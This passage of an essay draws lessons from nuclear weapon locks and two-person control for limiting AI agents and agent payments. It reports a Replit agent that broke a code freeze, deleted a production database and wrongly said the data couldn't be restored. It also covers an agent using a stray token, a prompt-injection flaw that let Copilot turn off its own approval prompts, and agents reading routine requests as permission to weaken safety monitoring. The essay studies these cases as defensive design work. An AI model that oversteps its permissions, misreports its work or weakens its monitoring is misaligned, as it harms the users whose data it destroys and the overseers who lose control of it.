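It's less clear how long such protection would hold against an expert. Some published accounts claim that even a national laboratory with a full set of drawings couldn't set off one of the later weapons without its code. Bellovin, who never had a security clearance, says more cautiously that bypassing the newest type doesn't appear to be possible. But Agnew said in 2005 that people with real access and enough time can bypass such devices "regardless of how clever" they are. He was talking about India and Pakistan, so he may not have had the newest American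 locks in mind. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) supports a modest view of the protection, since it credits PALs specifically with delaying unauthorized use. Delay is much more useful when guards are on their way to recover the weapon than when nobody knows it is missing.

### From combination locks to Category F

The locks developed over several decades, and their official categories reflect what each generation added. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists the older categories and describes PALs as supplements to the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. The table combines that list with later published descriptions.

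| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Blocks access to a part or circuit needed for arming |
| Category A | One four-digit code | Electromechanical switch, used on missile warheads |
| Category B | One four-digit code | Used on bombs; crews can operate it from the cockpit, and users can check the code and relock the weapon |
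| Category C | Six digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes; possibly just a later version of Category B |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | Different codes can unlock different groups of weapons, and others serve for training or for disabling the weapon; responds to tampering |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

The most useful change for a commander was probably the move to several codes in Category D. With a single code, anyone who learned it could unlock every weapon that shared it. Separate codes let the authorities release one group of weapons while the rest stayed locked.

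Elliott's table of the US stockpile shows that by about 2005, Category F locks were on three versions of the B61 bomb, all for fighter-bombers. The bombs and cruise missiles for heavy bombers had Category D locks. This pattern fits the origin of PALs, since fighter-bombers carry the American nuclear bombs at allied bases in Europe. Elliott lists the type of lock on ballistic missile warheads as unknown.

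### The order and the deployment

Kennedy's plan called for every NATO weapon to have a lock by August 1964. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had none. Some military commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Bellovin adds that the army and air force of one of the countries apparently confronted each other over them. This was very close to the danger the inspectors had described in 1960. It took another two years to finish fitting the locks.

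Many of those locks were still mechanical combination locks, the oldest kind. Wiesner had proposed them in 1962 as an interim measure for weapons that the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't easily refit, including the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. Both missiles still had them on the 1975 list, as did nuclear artillery shells and demolition charges. In 1981, almost 20 years after the order, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Many of these weapons therefore met Wiesner's first aim reasonably well but barely met his fourth.

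Anyone who judged the weapons by the order alone would have been badly wrong for more than a decade. Even counting the installed locks could mislead, because a lock does little if everyone knows its code. This reportedly happened with US-based missiles, when the crews' superiors set the code to eight zeros.

### An instruction is not a lock

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

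This account comes from Lemkin's posts and from a public reply by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Many news reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had panicked. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an error without access to what caused it.

The cause of the deletion matters less than that it was possible. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, like the 1961 order to commanders in Europe. It could work only if the agent kept it in view, recognized that the command would violate it, and put it ahead of its other goals. No system outside the agent had a record of the freeze, so the production database it was working with accepted the command.

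Instructions reduce the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, but a small failure rate adds up. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 occasions to break it. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the instruction at least once is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That risk might be acceptable for a rule about code formatting, but not for a rule against deleting the only copy of a company's records.

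A technical restriction applies to the action itself, so it holds whatever the agent has understood or decided. Most database systems let an administrator create an account that can read and add records but can't delete them. If the agent has only that account's credentials, the database rejects a deletion command whether the agent forgot the freeze, misread it or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. One way to tell a technical restriction from an instruction is to ask whether the action would still fail if the agent tried as hard as it could to carry it out.

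Some controls fall in between. A coding tool may refuse to run commands on a forbidden list, and the model can't persuade it to make an exception. But the model may be able to write a script that has the same effect as a forbidden command. In Wiesner's terms, the list is adequate against a slip but weak against a determined effort.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced several changes within days. The most important was an automatic separation between the development database, where the agent works, and the production database, which real users depend on. This is a lock in the sense used here, as long as the agent has no other route to production. Replit also began work on a mode in which users could plan and discuss changes without putting their code at risk, which would let the software enforce a freeze. Another change made the agent search Replit's documentation before acting. This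 may prevent some mistakes, but it still depends on what the agent does with the information. Masad also pointed to the existing one-click restore, which helps after a deletion but doesn't require anyone to authorize the deletion first.

The PocketOS deletion, which is better documented because the hosting company also published an account, shows how separation can fail. Separating development from production does little if the agent can find a production credential, as it did with the stray token in this case. The token's broad permissions made things worse, much as a single code for every weapon would.

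The nuclear design principles apply fairly directly to this case. Every deletion has to go through the host that stores the database, so the lock belongs there and not just on the dashboard.

The limit on wrong codes needs more adaptation. A modern credential is far too long for an agent to guess, but the agent can keep rewording a refused request. Stopping it after two refusals would cut the chance of approval in the earlier five-attempt example from 41% to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

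Tamper response doesn't carry over unchanged either. A weapon's designers can accept wrecking the weapon, because a useless weapon is much better than a stolen one that works. No company wants a database that erases itself when an agent probes its defenses, but it can tolerate the agent losing access. It should therefore revoke the agent's credentials and stop its session until a person has looked at what happened. This will sometimes interrupt an agent that was only trying an unusual but harmless approach. For most work, that means a delay, which is much easier to accept than the disabled weapons that worried Lemnitzer.

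General Stevenson's argument may be the most persuasive for companies tired of permission prompts. An agent that can't delete production data can safely do much of its other work without asking. With the Codex sandbox, for example, more than nine in ten of the actions OpenAI sampled needed no review.

However, a lock covers only the function it interrupts. An agent confined to a development database can still write code that deletes records. That code may do nothing harmful until the user publishes the application, when it runs with the application's production credentials. The agent never held those credentials, and a person authorized the release, quite possibly without knowing that it would delete records.

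## Keeping the authorization away from those it restrains

A coded lock restrains only people who don't have the code. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had put such locks on Minuteman, the US silo-based long-range missile. In January 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara answered, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" (Blair 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*).

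### The eight zeros

According to Blair, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had set the locks to 00000000. It worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of an authorized one. As part of the launch checklist, crews even had to confirm that every digit was set to zero. Two officers still had to turn keys to launch, but they needed nothing from the President to unlock the missiles.

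The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon if it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) adds that the military described a launch as two separate processes, enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch, using codes that the launch centers don't store.

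Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's technical manuals. In the June 1973 edition, the launch center's enable panel has eight code switches, set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turns a separate switch, and the checklist has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition adds a step in which the crew enters an unlock code before turning that switch. Blair objects that the Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before launch, but did not mention that this requirement began only in 1977.

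The 1973 manual is good evidence of how the panel looked in peacetime. "Normal conditions" might not include a war, but a crew that had to dial in a different code would presumably have found that step in the checklist. Blair also relies on his own memory of what happened in a real firing sequence, and says thousands of former crew members could confirm it.

The Air Force's denial may still be true if read very literally. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes newer equipment that needs both a secure code in the panel and an unlock code from the launch order. If the older panel also held a secure code, the zeros may have been only the setting that released it, and the missiles may never have received eight zeros. This is a guess, and even if it is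 right, the denial was an inadequate answer to Congress, because the crew still had everything they needed.

The best evidence on that point is SAC's official history of 1977, which its historians finished in August 1978, long before the dispute over the zeros. In the passage Blair quotes, the historians explain that a launch center had been able to launch on its own, and that SAC had to remove the enable code from the center to end this. The passage doesn't give the code's digits, but it confirms that the crews worked alongside the code that was supposed to restrain them.

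Commonplace Facts reports that Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, also supported Blair's broader account that SAC resisted technical safeguards. His comment is about SAC's attitude, so it can't settle what was on the panel. Blair is probably right about the zeros, but the case against the old arrangement doesn't depend on them.

### Rivet Save

SAC removed the code under Rivet Save, a program meant mainly to save money on crews. Nuclear Companion says the program cut the number of crew members by a third. Shifts fell from 36 hours to 24, and one of the two officers on duty could now sleep in the launch center. Until then, a safety rule had required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it. To permit this officially, SAC needed another way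 to stop the officer who was awake from acting alone.

The new panel could enable the missiles only with an unlock code that the launch center didn't have. Higher authority would send the code as part of the launch order. If no order came, the missiles would not respond to the crew's launch commands. Before the change, crews determined to launch were technically able to do so even if the President had refused to give the order or was out of contact.

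The SAC history gives staffing as the reason the locks were activated. As with General Stevenson and his dispersed bombs, the military embraced a lock when it made something else possible. Blair had pressed the Air Force to activate the locks after he left in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article about the danger of terrorists seizing a launch center. Readers of his 2004 column could easily assume that the article led to the activation, because the column follows its account of the article with the sentence "The locks were activated in 1977".

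Moving the code also mattered for bombers. Blair (2014) says in *Mad Fiction* that bombs in storage had active PALs, but crews set the PALs to zero when they loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert. After that, the crews relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay.

### A signal that a person has to enter

Engineers found a different way to make human input necessary for protecting nuclear weapons from accidents, which they also needed. In many older bombs, a small motor moved the arming switch to "ready" when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that loose wires in a crash could supply the same voltage, and that a bored crew member could operate the switch by playing with the control. Sensors that waited for a certain acceleration or air pressure didn't solve the problem, because a bomb that falls out of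 a damaged aircraft can experience much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. It failed to detonate only because a single low-voltage switch was still set to "safe".

Engineers at Sandia responded in the following decade with the stronglink, a rugged mechanical switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that detonate the weapon. It closes only when it receives a "unique signal", a fixed sequence of two kinds of pulse. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the process to walking through a maze with no way back. Each correct pulse moves the switch forward one position, and a wrong pulse locks it in a safe state.

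Modern sequences have 24 steps, so a source that produced pulses at random would have one chance in about 17 million (2²⁴) of producing the right sequence. But a damaged circuit may be biased. A short circuit might keep repeating the same pulse, for example. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend patterns that biased sources are even less likely to produce than a random source is.

A weapon typically has two stronglinks. One responds to a signal showing that the weapon is following its expected flight path, which a sensing system on board often stores. The other responds to a signal of human intent. According to the Department of Defense, the weapon can't store the intent signal, so a person has to enter it. If the weapon's memory held the whole 24-pulse sequence, a fault would only have to trigger the circuit that played it back, rather than produce every pulse correctly.

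Spray and Cooper say the intent signal's pattern is usually unclassified and fixed, so the signal does little to stop a thief. This is reasonable for a safety device, because publishing the pattern doesn't make a short circuit any more likely to produce it. Publishing a PAL code, however, would defeat the purpose of the PAL.

### Intent, entitlement and correctness

An authorization may prove that someone intended the action, that they were entitled to order it, or that the decision was right. It's easy to mistake proof of one for proof of the others.

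If a Minuteman crew had decided to launch on its own in 1973, the two officers would have shown beyond doubt that they meant to launch, but the equipment had no way to check whether they had the right to. In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the agent's valid token gave the host technical proof that whoever sent the request was entitled to delete the database, but no person meant to delete it.

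It is harder to design a signal that is given only when it should be. In 1979 a computer at the North American air defense command mistakenly sent out data from a simulation of a full-scale Soviet attack. Blair says the data reached all the major nuclear command centers and set off extensive precautionary steps. If the President had ordered retaliation, he would have meant the order and had the authority to give it, and every lock would have opened as designed, even though there was no attack.

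Confirmation screens for software mostly test intent. Some services make users type a database's name before deleting it, which catches accidental clicks. But an agent that can read the name can also type it, so the typed name no longer shows that a person wanted the deletion. The nuclear rule against storing the intent signal in the weapon addresses the same weakness, because a signal the machine can generate is not evidence of human intent.

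### The order and the code

A Minuteman launch order contains an authorization message and an enabling code. The crew checks the message to confirm that the President has ordered a launch, and equipment checks the code that unlocks the missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the crew verifies that the message is authentic before opening the safe that holds the launch keys.

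A launch order can be valid without a working unlock code, and a code can work without a valid order. A crew might receive a genuine order with a garbled code and be unable to carry it out. Someone with a stolen code could unlock the missiles without a launch order. The codes that the President carries prove the President's identity to the military but don't unlock the weapons, so stealing them wouldn't be enough to fire a missile.

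Keeping the unlock code out of the launch center also helps against forgery. Before 1977, a forger only had to convince the crews. Since then, a forged order has also needed the correct unlock code, which even a completely deceived officer can't supply. This extra protection disappears if the forger obtains a real order, since that contains both the code and what is needed to convince the crews.

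### How many people should hold the code

Taking a code away from the crews leaves the question of who should have it. Giving it to many command posts creates more places where someone could steal or misuse it, but if only a few hold it, an enemy might destroy them all, as General Lemnitzer feared in 1962. The declassified American studies that Blair discusses concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could have destroyed both the US leadership and its means of sending launch orders.

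Suppose each post independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the code and a 50% chance of surviving an attack. The table shows what happens as the number of posts grows.

| Posts holding the code | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that no post survives an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |

Going from one post to five greatly improves survivability for a modest loss of control. Going from five to ten is a much worse trade-off. The numbers are invented, and the last column is too optimistic because real posts wouldn't be independent; an enemy would try to hit them all at once. The United States appears to have chosen a middle course with its PAL codes, distributing them fairly widely but not to the commanders of individual weapons.

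A leak does more harm when many units share the same code. Blair describes an officer at a Titan II missile site who gave the Soviet Union launch codes and attack options that the whole nuclear force used. The officer also revealed a word that appeared in every order to carry out the nuclear war plan. By listening for that word, the Soviets could have recognized an attack order before American crews finished authenticating it.

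The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes for Minuteman, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. The Air Force replaces the launch and enable codes every year, and crews have begun sending the new ones from the launch centers, which saves maintenance teams a trip to each silo. Regular replacement limits the damage from an unnoticed theft, because a code that leaks at a random point in the year remains useful for six months on average.

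Custody still depends on ordinary people doing dull work. In July 2008, three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, fell asleep while responsible for watching a container of launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force found the codes had remained locked up and uncompromised. The three lost their certification for missile work, and the magazine later reported that six more officers, including two squadron commanders, faced sanctions. The locked container kept the codes secure while the guards slept, which is a good argument for using both locks and guards.

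### Agents that carry the user's keys

Many coding agents run on a developer's computer under the developer's account, so they can often read the same files and use the same saved logins as the developer. Browser agents may not need a password, because a website where the user is already logged in treats the agent's clicks as the user's. These agents are in roughly the position of a Minuteman crew before 1977, since they already have what they need to act.

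A company may not know how much its agents can reach. The PocketOS agent found its token while working on something else, so a list of the credentials the company had chosen to give it would not have included that token. To find out what an agent can do without approval, someone has to check everything its account can read.

SAC's remedy carries over fairly well. The company can move the credential for dangerous actions to a system that the agent can't read, and require a person's approval to use it. It's safer for that system to carry out the approved deletion itself than to hand the credential to the agent, which could keep it and use it on another database.

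Making tokens expire after an hour stops an agent from using one it finds on a laptop months later, as long as nothing on the laptop can renew it. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so expiry doesn't protect against an agent that finds a token while it still works.

Most companies can limit such credentials to very few people without much harm. If the only two engineers who can approve deleting a database are on a plane, the deletion waits until they land, and the company pays for some extra storage. Some deletions are more urgent, such as removing corrupted data during a repair, but a company rarely has to plan for someone killing all its approvers at once.

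Permission settings need the same protection as credentials. The Minuteman locks were meant to restrain SAC, but SAC controlled their setting and so could defeat them. An agent that can edit its own permissions can defeat them in the same way. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger and others reported it. The agent could edit project files without approval, including the file that set whether it needed approval to run commands. An attacker who hid instructions in material the agent read could get it to turn off that approval requirement.

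PegasusAI Studio prompts the user before any write that could change these settings. This is a sensible precaution, but the user might approve the change without understanding it. Claude Code also lets an employer deploy settings that individual users can't override. This is stronger, provided the agent doesn't have administrator rights on the computer. Many developers have those rights, and their agents may inherit them. An agent that gets past all of these controls can turn off every prompt, but it still can't delete a database if the necessary credential is on a system it can't access.

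## Tying each approval to one exact action

Once a dangerous credential is out of an agent's reach, a person has to decide when to use it. If the lock opens for any approval, a genuine approval can still allow the wrong action. An engineer might approve deleting a test database, and the command might then run against the live one. Or the engineer might agree to "clean up old databases", thinking of two, and the agent might delete nine.

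### What the signers at Bybit approved

Around 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Several employees signed the transfer, as Bybit required. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, staff realized something was wrong only after the funds had moved.

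The FBI's notice gives the amount, the date and the culprit, so the explanation of what failed comes mainly from the companies. Bybit's signers used a wallet service called Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and, through it, proposed a disguised malicious transaction. Bybit said that the attackers were able to "totally deceive signers", and that two outside firms had found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's own systems.

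Bybit had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but Safe's statement supports its account. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an analyst, Fierman, whose account is less flattering to Bybit. Fierman says the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer from offline storage to an online wallet and approved it without checking the full details on the separate device that held their keys.

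The signatures were tied to an exact action. A signature on a cryptocurrency transaction is valid only for that transaction, so altering the transaction afterwards would have voided the signature. The thieves didn't need to alter it, because the signers had already signed the harmful version, which didn't match what their screens showed.

For an approval to be exact, what the approver sees must therefore match what they sign, and what they sign must match what the system does. Bybit's check was binding because the transfer needed the signatures. But the false display showed the signers a transfer they had no reason to refuse, which brought *d*, the share of harmful requests that approvers refuse, close to zero.

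### One code for one amount and one payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments, citing their higher risk of fraud. The code a customer uses to approve a payment is valid for only one amount and one payee.

Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The provider must also generate a code specific to both, and accept only a code that corresponds to what the payer originally agreed to. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods.

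Suppose Maria approves a transfer of €500 to her landlord. In one possible design, her banking app combines the amount, the landlord's account number and a secret key to calculate a six-digit code. Malicious software then changes the amount to €5,000 on its way to the bank. The bank uses the same key to calculate the code for €5,000, gets a different result and refuses the payment. The two codes have about a one in a million chance of matching. A code that proved only Maria's identity would have worked for either amount.

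The protection depends on where the change happens:

| Maria sees | Her code covers | The bank receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €500 | €5,000 | The code doesn't match, so the bank refuses |
| €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 | The bank pays only if Maria approves the larger sum |
| €500 | €5,000 | €5,000 | The code matches, so the bank pays |

The last row shows the Bybit failure on a smaller scale, and no code can detect it. Article 5 deals with it separately by requiring providers to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees at every phase of the process. One way to do this is to show the amount on a separate device from the one that prepared the payment. Bybit's signers apparently had such a device, but it helps only if people read it.

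The rule is also looser when one approval covers many payments. A company paying its suppliers can approve the whole batch with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers.

The wording for batches leaves out the individual amounts. If a batch pays €500 to one supplier and €5,000 to another, swapping the two sums changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A bank can catch the swap by calculating the code from the entire file, but the approver may still approve thousands of lines without reading them. Approving an agent's plan is similar in that the approver judges the whole and trusts most of the parts without checking them.

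### Signed mandates for agents that shop

Dynamic linking works best when a person is there to see the final amount. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for purchases by AI agents, including those made while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Merchants and payment companies check a signed "mandate" that records what the user authorized, instead of relying on what the agent tells them.

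AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the amount, the payee and the card or account.

When the user is present, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and prices.
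2. The agent puts a hash of that record into both mandates. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user, who authenticates and consents. The trusted surface has to be ordinary deterministic software, without a language model.
4. The payment companies check the payment mandate and release a payment token for this purchase.
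5. The merchant checks that the fingerprint still matches the current basket before it takes the payment.

The fingerprint covers more than dynamic linking does. If an agent replaced a €500 washing machine with €500 of gift cards from the same shop, the amount and payee would stay the same, but the fingerprint would change.

The confirmation screen could still mislead the user. In one example in AP2's documentation, the agent sends the text for that screen separately from the mandate the user will sign. Both describe the same $150 purchase of a pet rabbit. If they differed, the user would see one transaction and sign another, as Bybit's signers did. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandate's contents, so a sound implementation has to check that the two agree instead of just showing the agent's text.

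#### Approving limits in advance

AP2 calls a mandate "closed" when it covers one specific purchase. A user who won't be present can instead sign an "open" mandate, which sets limits. The agent later finds a suitable purchase and signs for it with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the user's limits. In the documentation's example, the user allows one pair of a particular sneaker, from one merchant, for up to $200 within an hour, and the agent buys the pair for $199.

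An open mandate is not a binding check on the individual purchase, because the purchase goes ahead even if the user is asleep. But it is much safer than clicking "don't ask again", because other companies enforce its limits. If a company doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the purchase as failing that limit.

The limits can enforce only what the user and the software manage to express. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The standard limits can enforce the price cap, but to enforce the location, the mandate would have to list the acceptable tickets, which the user may not know in advance. Developers can define new kinds of limit, and an uncertain merchant can ask the user to come back and confirm. If neither happens, the agent might buy seats at the back of the hall, and the signed mandate would show that the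 user had authorized the purchase.

Reuse is a more serious gap. An agent that used a $200 mandate in three shops at once could spend $600. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing the earlier attempt failed. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests putting the agent's signing key behind deterministic code that checks each mandate first. It also says that payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to. A compulsory check by these companies would be stronger because the agent doesn't control their systems.

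AP2 also leaves several matters outside its scope, including how one agent passes its authority to another and how the parties settle a dispute. Most importantly, it doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants before it drafts the mandate. If the user will be absent for the purchase, the agent must first repeat its understanding back to them, but a user who misses a mistake at that point will sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

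#### The state of the standards

Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced this in April, along with Mastercard's contribution of Verifiable Intent, and said its members would review and further develop both. AP2 is therefore not yet a settled standard. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, listed auditable limits and the ability to withdraw an agent's authority as work still to be done, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

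Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, which could cause problems when systems using different standards interact. Suppose a user sets a monthly budget under one standard, but the next system doesn't support budgets. If that system ignores limits it doesn't recognize, the agent can overspend. AP2's rule of treating an unknown limit as a failure would prevent this. It would also block some legitimate purchases, but that is less harmful than overspending.

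### How far an approval reaches and how long it lasts

An approval needs a scope (what it allows) and an expiry (when it ends). American launch procedures seem to handle scope much better than expiry, according to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020). If the President orders a limited nuclear strike, the crews receive a selective unlock code that works only for specific missiles and targets. They also have the keys to launch other missiles, but lack the codes.

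When ordering a limited strike, the President has reasons to send codes for back-up strikes too, or even a universal code that would let crews launch all their missiles. A missile might fail, the target might survive, or the President might lose contact while moving to a safer place. Nothing relocks those weapons after the first strike. Submarine crews can pause a launch sequence and resume it later without repeating the whole checklist.

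If the President then decided against further strikes, the unused codes would keep working until someone replaced them. People would have to carry new codes to each missile base and submarine. Blair and colleagues say a code change at a missile base often takes a full day, while a submarine may need days or weeks just to return to port.

This argument depends on the President sending more codes than the first strike needs. No President has ever ordered a limited nuclear strike, so we can only guess how likely that is. A President who sent only the selective code would avoid most of the problem. But a President might plausibly send the extra codes for fear that communications would break down, a fear General Lemnitzer raised in 1962. That fear would be strongest after nuclear weapons had started to fall.

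Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can both offer full flexibility in war and rule out unauthorized launches, so the United States should rely less on limited strikes. A narrower lesson is easier to accept than this broad claim about strategy. An authorization that lasts until someone cancels it is most likely to outlast its purpose in a crisis, when cancelling it is hardest.

Automatic expiry avoids this, but a weapon's code might expire before a crew could carry out a valid order. For most companies, expiry only means that the agent has to ask again. AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task.

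The documentation also says that agents should let users manage their active mandates. But a user who cancels a mandate inside the agent's own app may not have stopped it, because a merchant that receives a copy would still find a valid signature. Version 0.2 does not cover cancellation through external trusted surfaces. An expiry date is part of the mandate, so it still works if the cancellation never reaches the merchant.

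Time is a crude limit for software, though. An hour-long approval would leave time for 400 deletions as quick as the one at PocketOS, while a single-use approval would allow only one. Repeated payments need a combination of limits. Under a mandate for up to $200 a month over a year, the user could lose $2,400. Adding a total budget of $1,000 would more than halve the possible loss, although the agent could still spend it all within five months.

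#### What to fix when the action is a command

The amount and payee describe a bank transfer almost completely, but a computer command is harder to specify. If an engineer approves running a cleanup script, the approval should cover the script's contents as well as its name, because an agent that can edit the file can change what the script does. The approval also has to specify the database, or a command approved for a test system could run unchanged on the live one.

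Even the same command on the same database can have a different effect later. Suppose an engineer approves deleting every customer account that has had no orders for a year, and at 9:00 the command matches 40 accounts. At noon a faulty update wipes part of the order history, and the command now matches 4,000. The larger deletion would have been prevented if the approval had named those 40 accounts or expired at 9:05.

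Codex comes close to tying each approval to one exact action when a user overrules its automated reviewer, because the approval is narrow, allows only one retry, and then expires automatically.

### Permission that nobody gave

An agent may also infer authority that no one meant to grant. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. By contrast, a missile crew left with a universal code would have received its authority from the President.

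Ordinary instructions leave a lot unsaid, and agents are useful partly because they fill in the gaps. Someone who asks an agent to get a program's tests passing presumably expects it to edit the program, and may be happy for it to install a missing component. They probably don't expect it to turn off a security check that slows the tests down, but the request doesn't rule that out. An agent that read every instruction as narrowly as possible would ask about everything, and its users would start approving its requests without reading them.

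A better approach is to let agents infer approval in everyday work but not for a short list of serious actions. The system that controls the monitoring can block any change to it without an approval that names that exact change. Then it doesn't matter how the agent interprets a request to speed up the tests. This also guards against wrongly inferring consent, which was behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its automated reviewer.

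### What an exact approval proves

AP2 describes its mandates as usable evidence of what the user saw. That is fair if the trusted surface worked properly, but the user may not have understood what they saw. People can approve the exact payment that goes out and still be badly mistaken about it, as Citibank's staff were in 2020. An exact prompt might not have saved PocketOS either, because an engineer who saw the agent's actual request to Railway might have approved it without realizing what it would do to the backups.

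Precision can make an approval harder to understand. A hash identifies a script exactly, but a person can't tell from it what the script does. The full text is just as exact, but few approvers will work through 300 lines of code. A one-sentence summary is easy to read, but it can leave out a harmful line, and the agent may have written the summary itself. AP2 can largely avoid this trade-off because a shopping basket is a short list of items and prices that simple software can display accurately, but many of the actions that companies most want a person to approve have no display that is both short and accurate.

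Exact records can also shift blame onto the person who approved the action. A signed mandate helps a merchant show that a customer authorized a purchase, and a signed approval would help a software vendor show that an engineer authorized a deletion. If the engineer had no realistic way to understand the command, the signature mostly protects the vendor.

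## Requiring two people

If one engineer can approve a command without understanding it, a company might ask a second engineer to approve it too. Two-person control means that no one can carry out an action or reach an asset alone. The second person may be there to stop a colleague who means harm or to catch a colleague's mistake. A lock can ensure that the second person takes part, but not that they notice anything, so two-person control is less reliable against mistakes than against deliberate harm.

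### Engineered and procedural control

*Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia (Pedersen, 2017), distinguishes two ways of enforcing two-person control. Engineered control uses hardware or software to make it very hard for one person to act alone, for example by fitting a vault with two locks and giving the keys to different people. Procedural control depends on people following a rule, such as a requirement that two employees be present when the vault is opened. With only the rule in place, one employee could still open the vault alone by breaking it.

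Banks used two-person control long before nuclear weapons existed. Safe deposit boxes were designed to need two keys, held by different people. But in September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants at safe deposit companies often handled both keys to a customer's box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. It blamed the attendants' "extreme courtesy" or the customers' laziness. The committee suggested that companies never keep a renter's key, and that two people be present whenever the vault was opened or closed.

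Requiring two keys to open a safe deposit box was mainly a way to limit the company's liability. If a customer claimed that something was missing, the company was in a better position if it could show that it could not open the box alone. A signed approval can protect a software vendor in much the same way.

American missile submarines relied on procedure for much longer than land-based missiles did. A Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites found that the submarines' weapons still had no PALs in 1987. The crew heard an announcement that launch orders had arrived, and two teams of officers verified the orders. Until then, people outside the launch sequence held the keys. This made it very difficult for a lone officer to launch a missile, but the procedure depended on enough of the crew refusing to take part in an unauthorized launch. According to the Department of Defense, submarine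 crews now also need an authorization code from outside the submarine.

### Splitting a code

A code can enforce two-person control if nobody knows all of it. When American personnel reset the codes on early PALs, two people each set half of the code. On a five-digit mechanical lock, each person had two secret digits, and both could see the middle digit.

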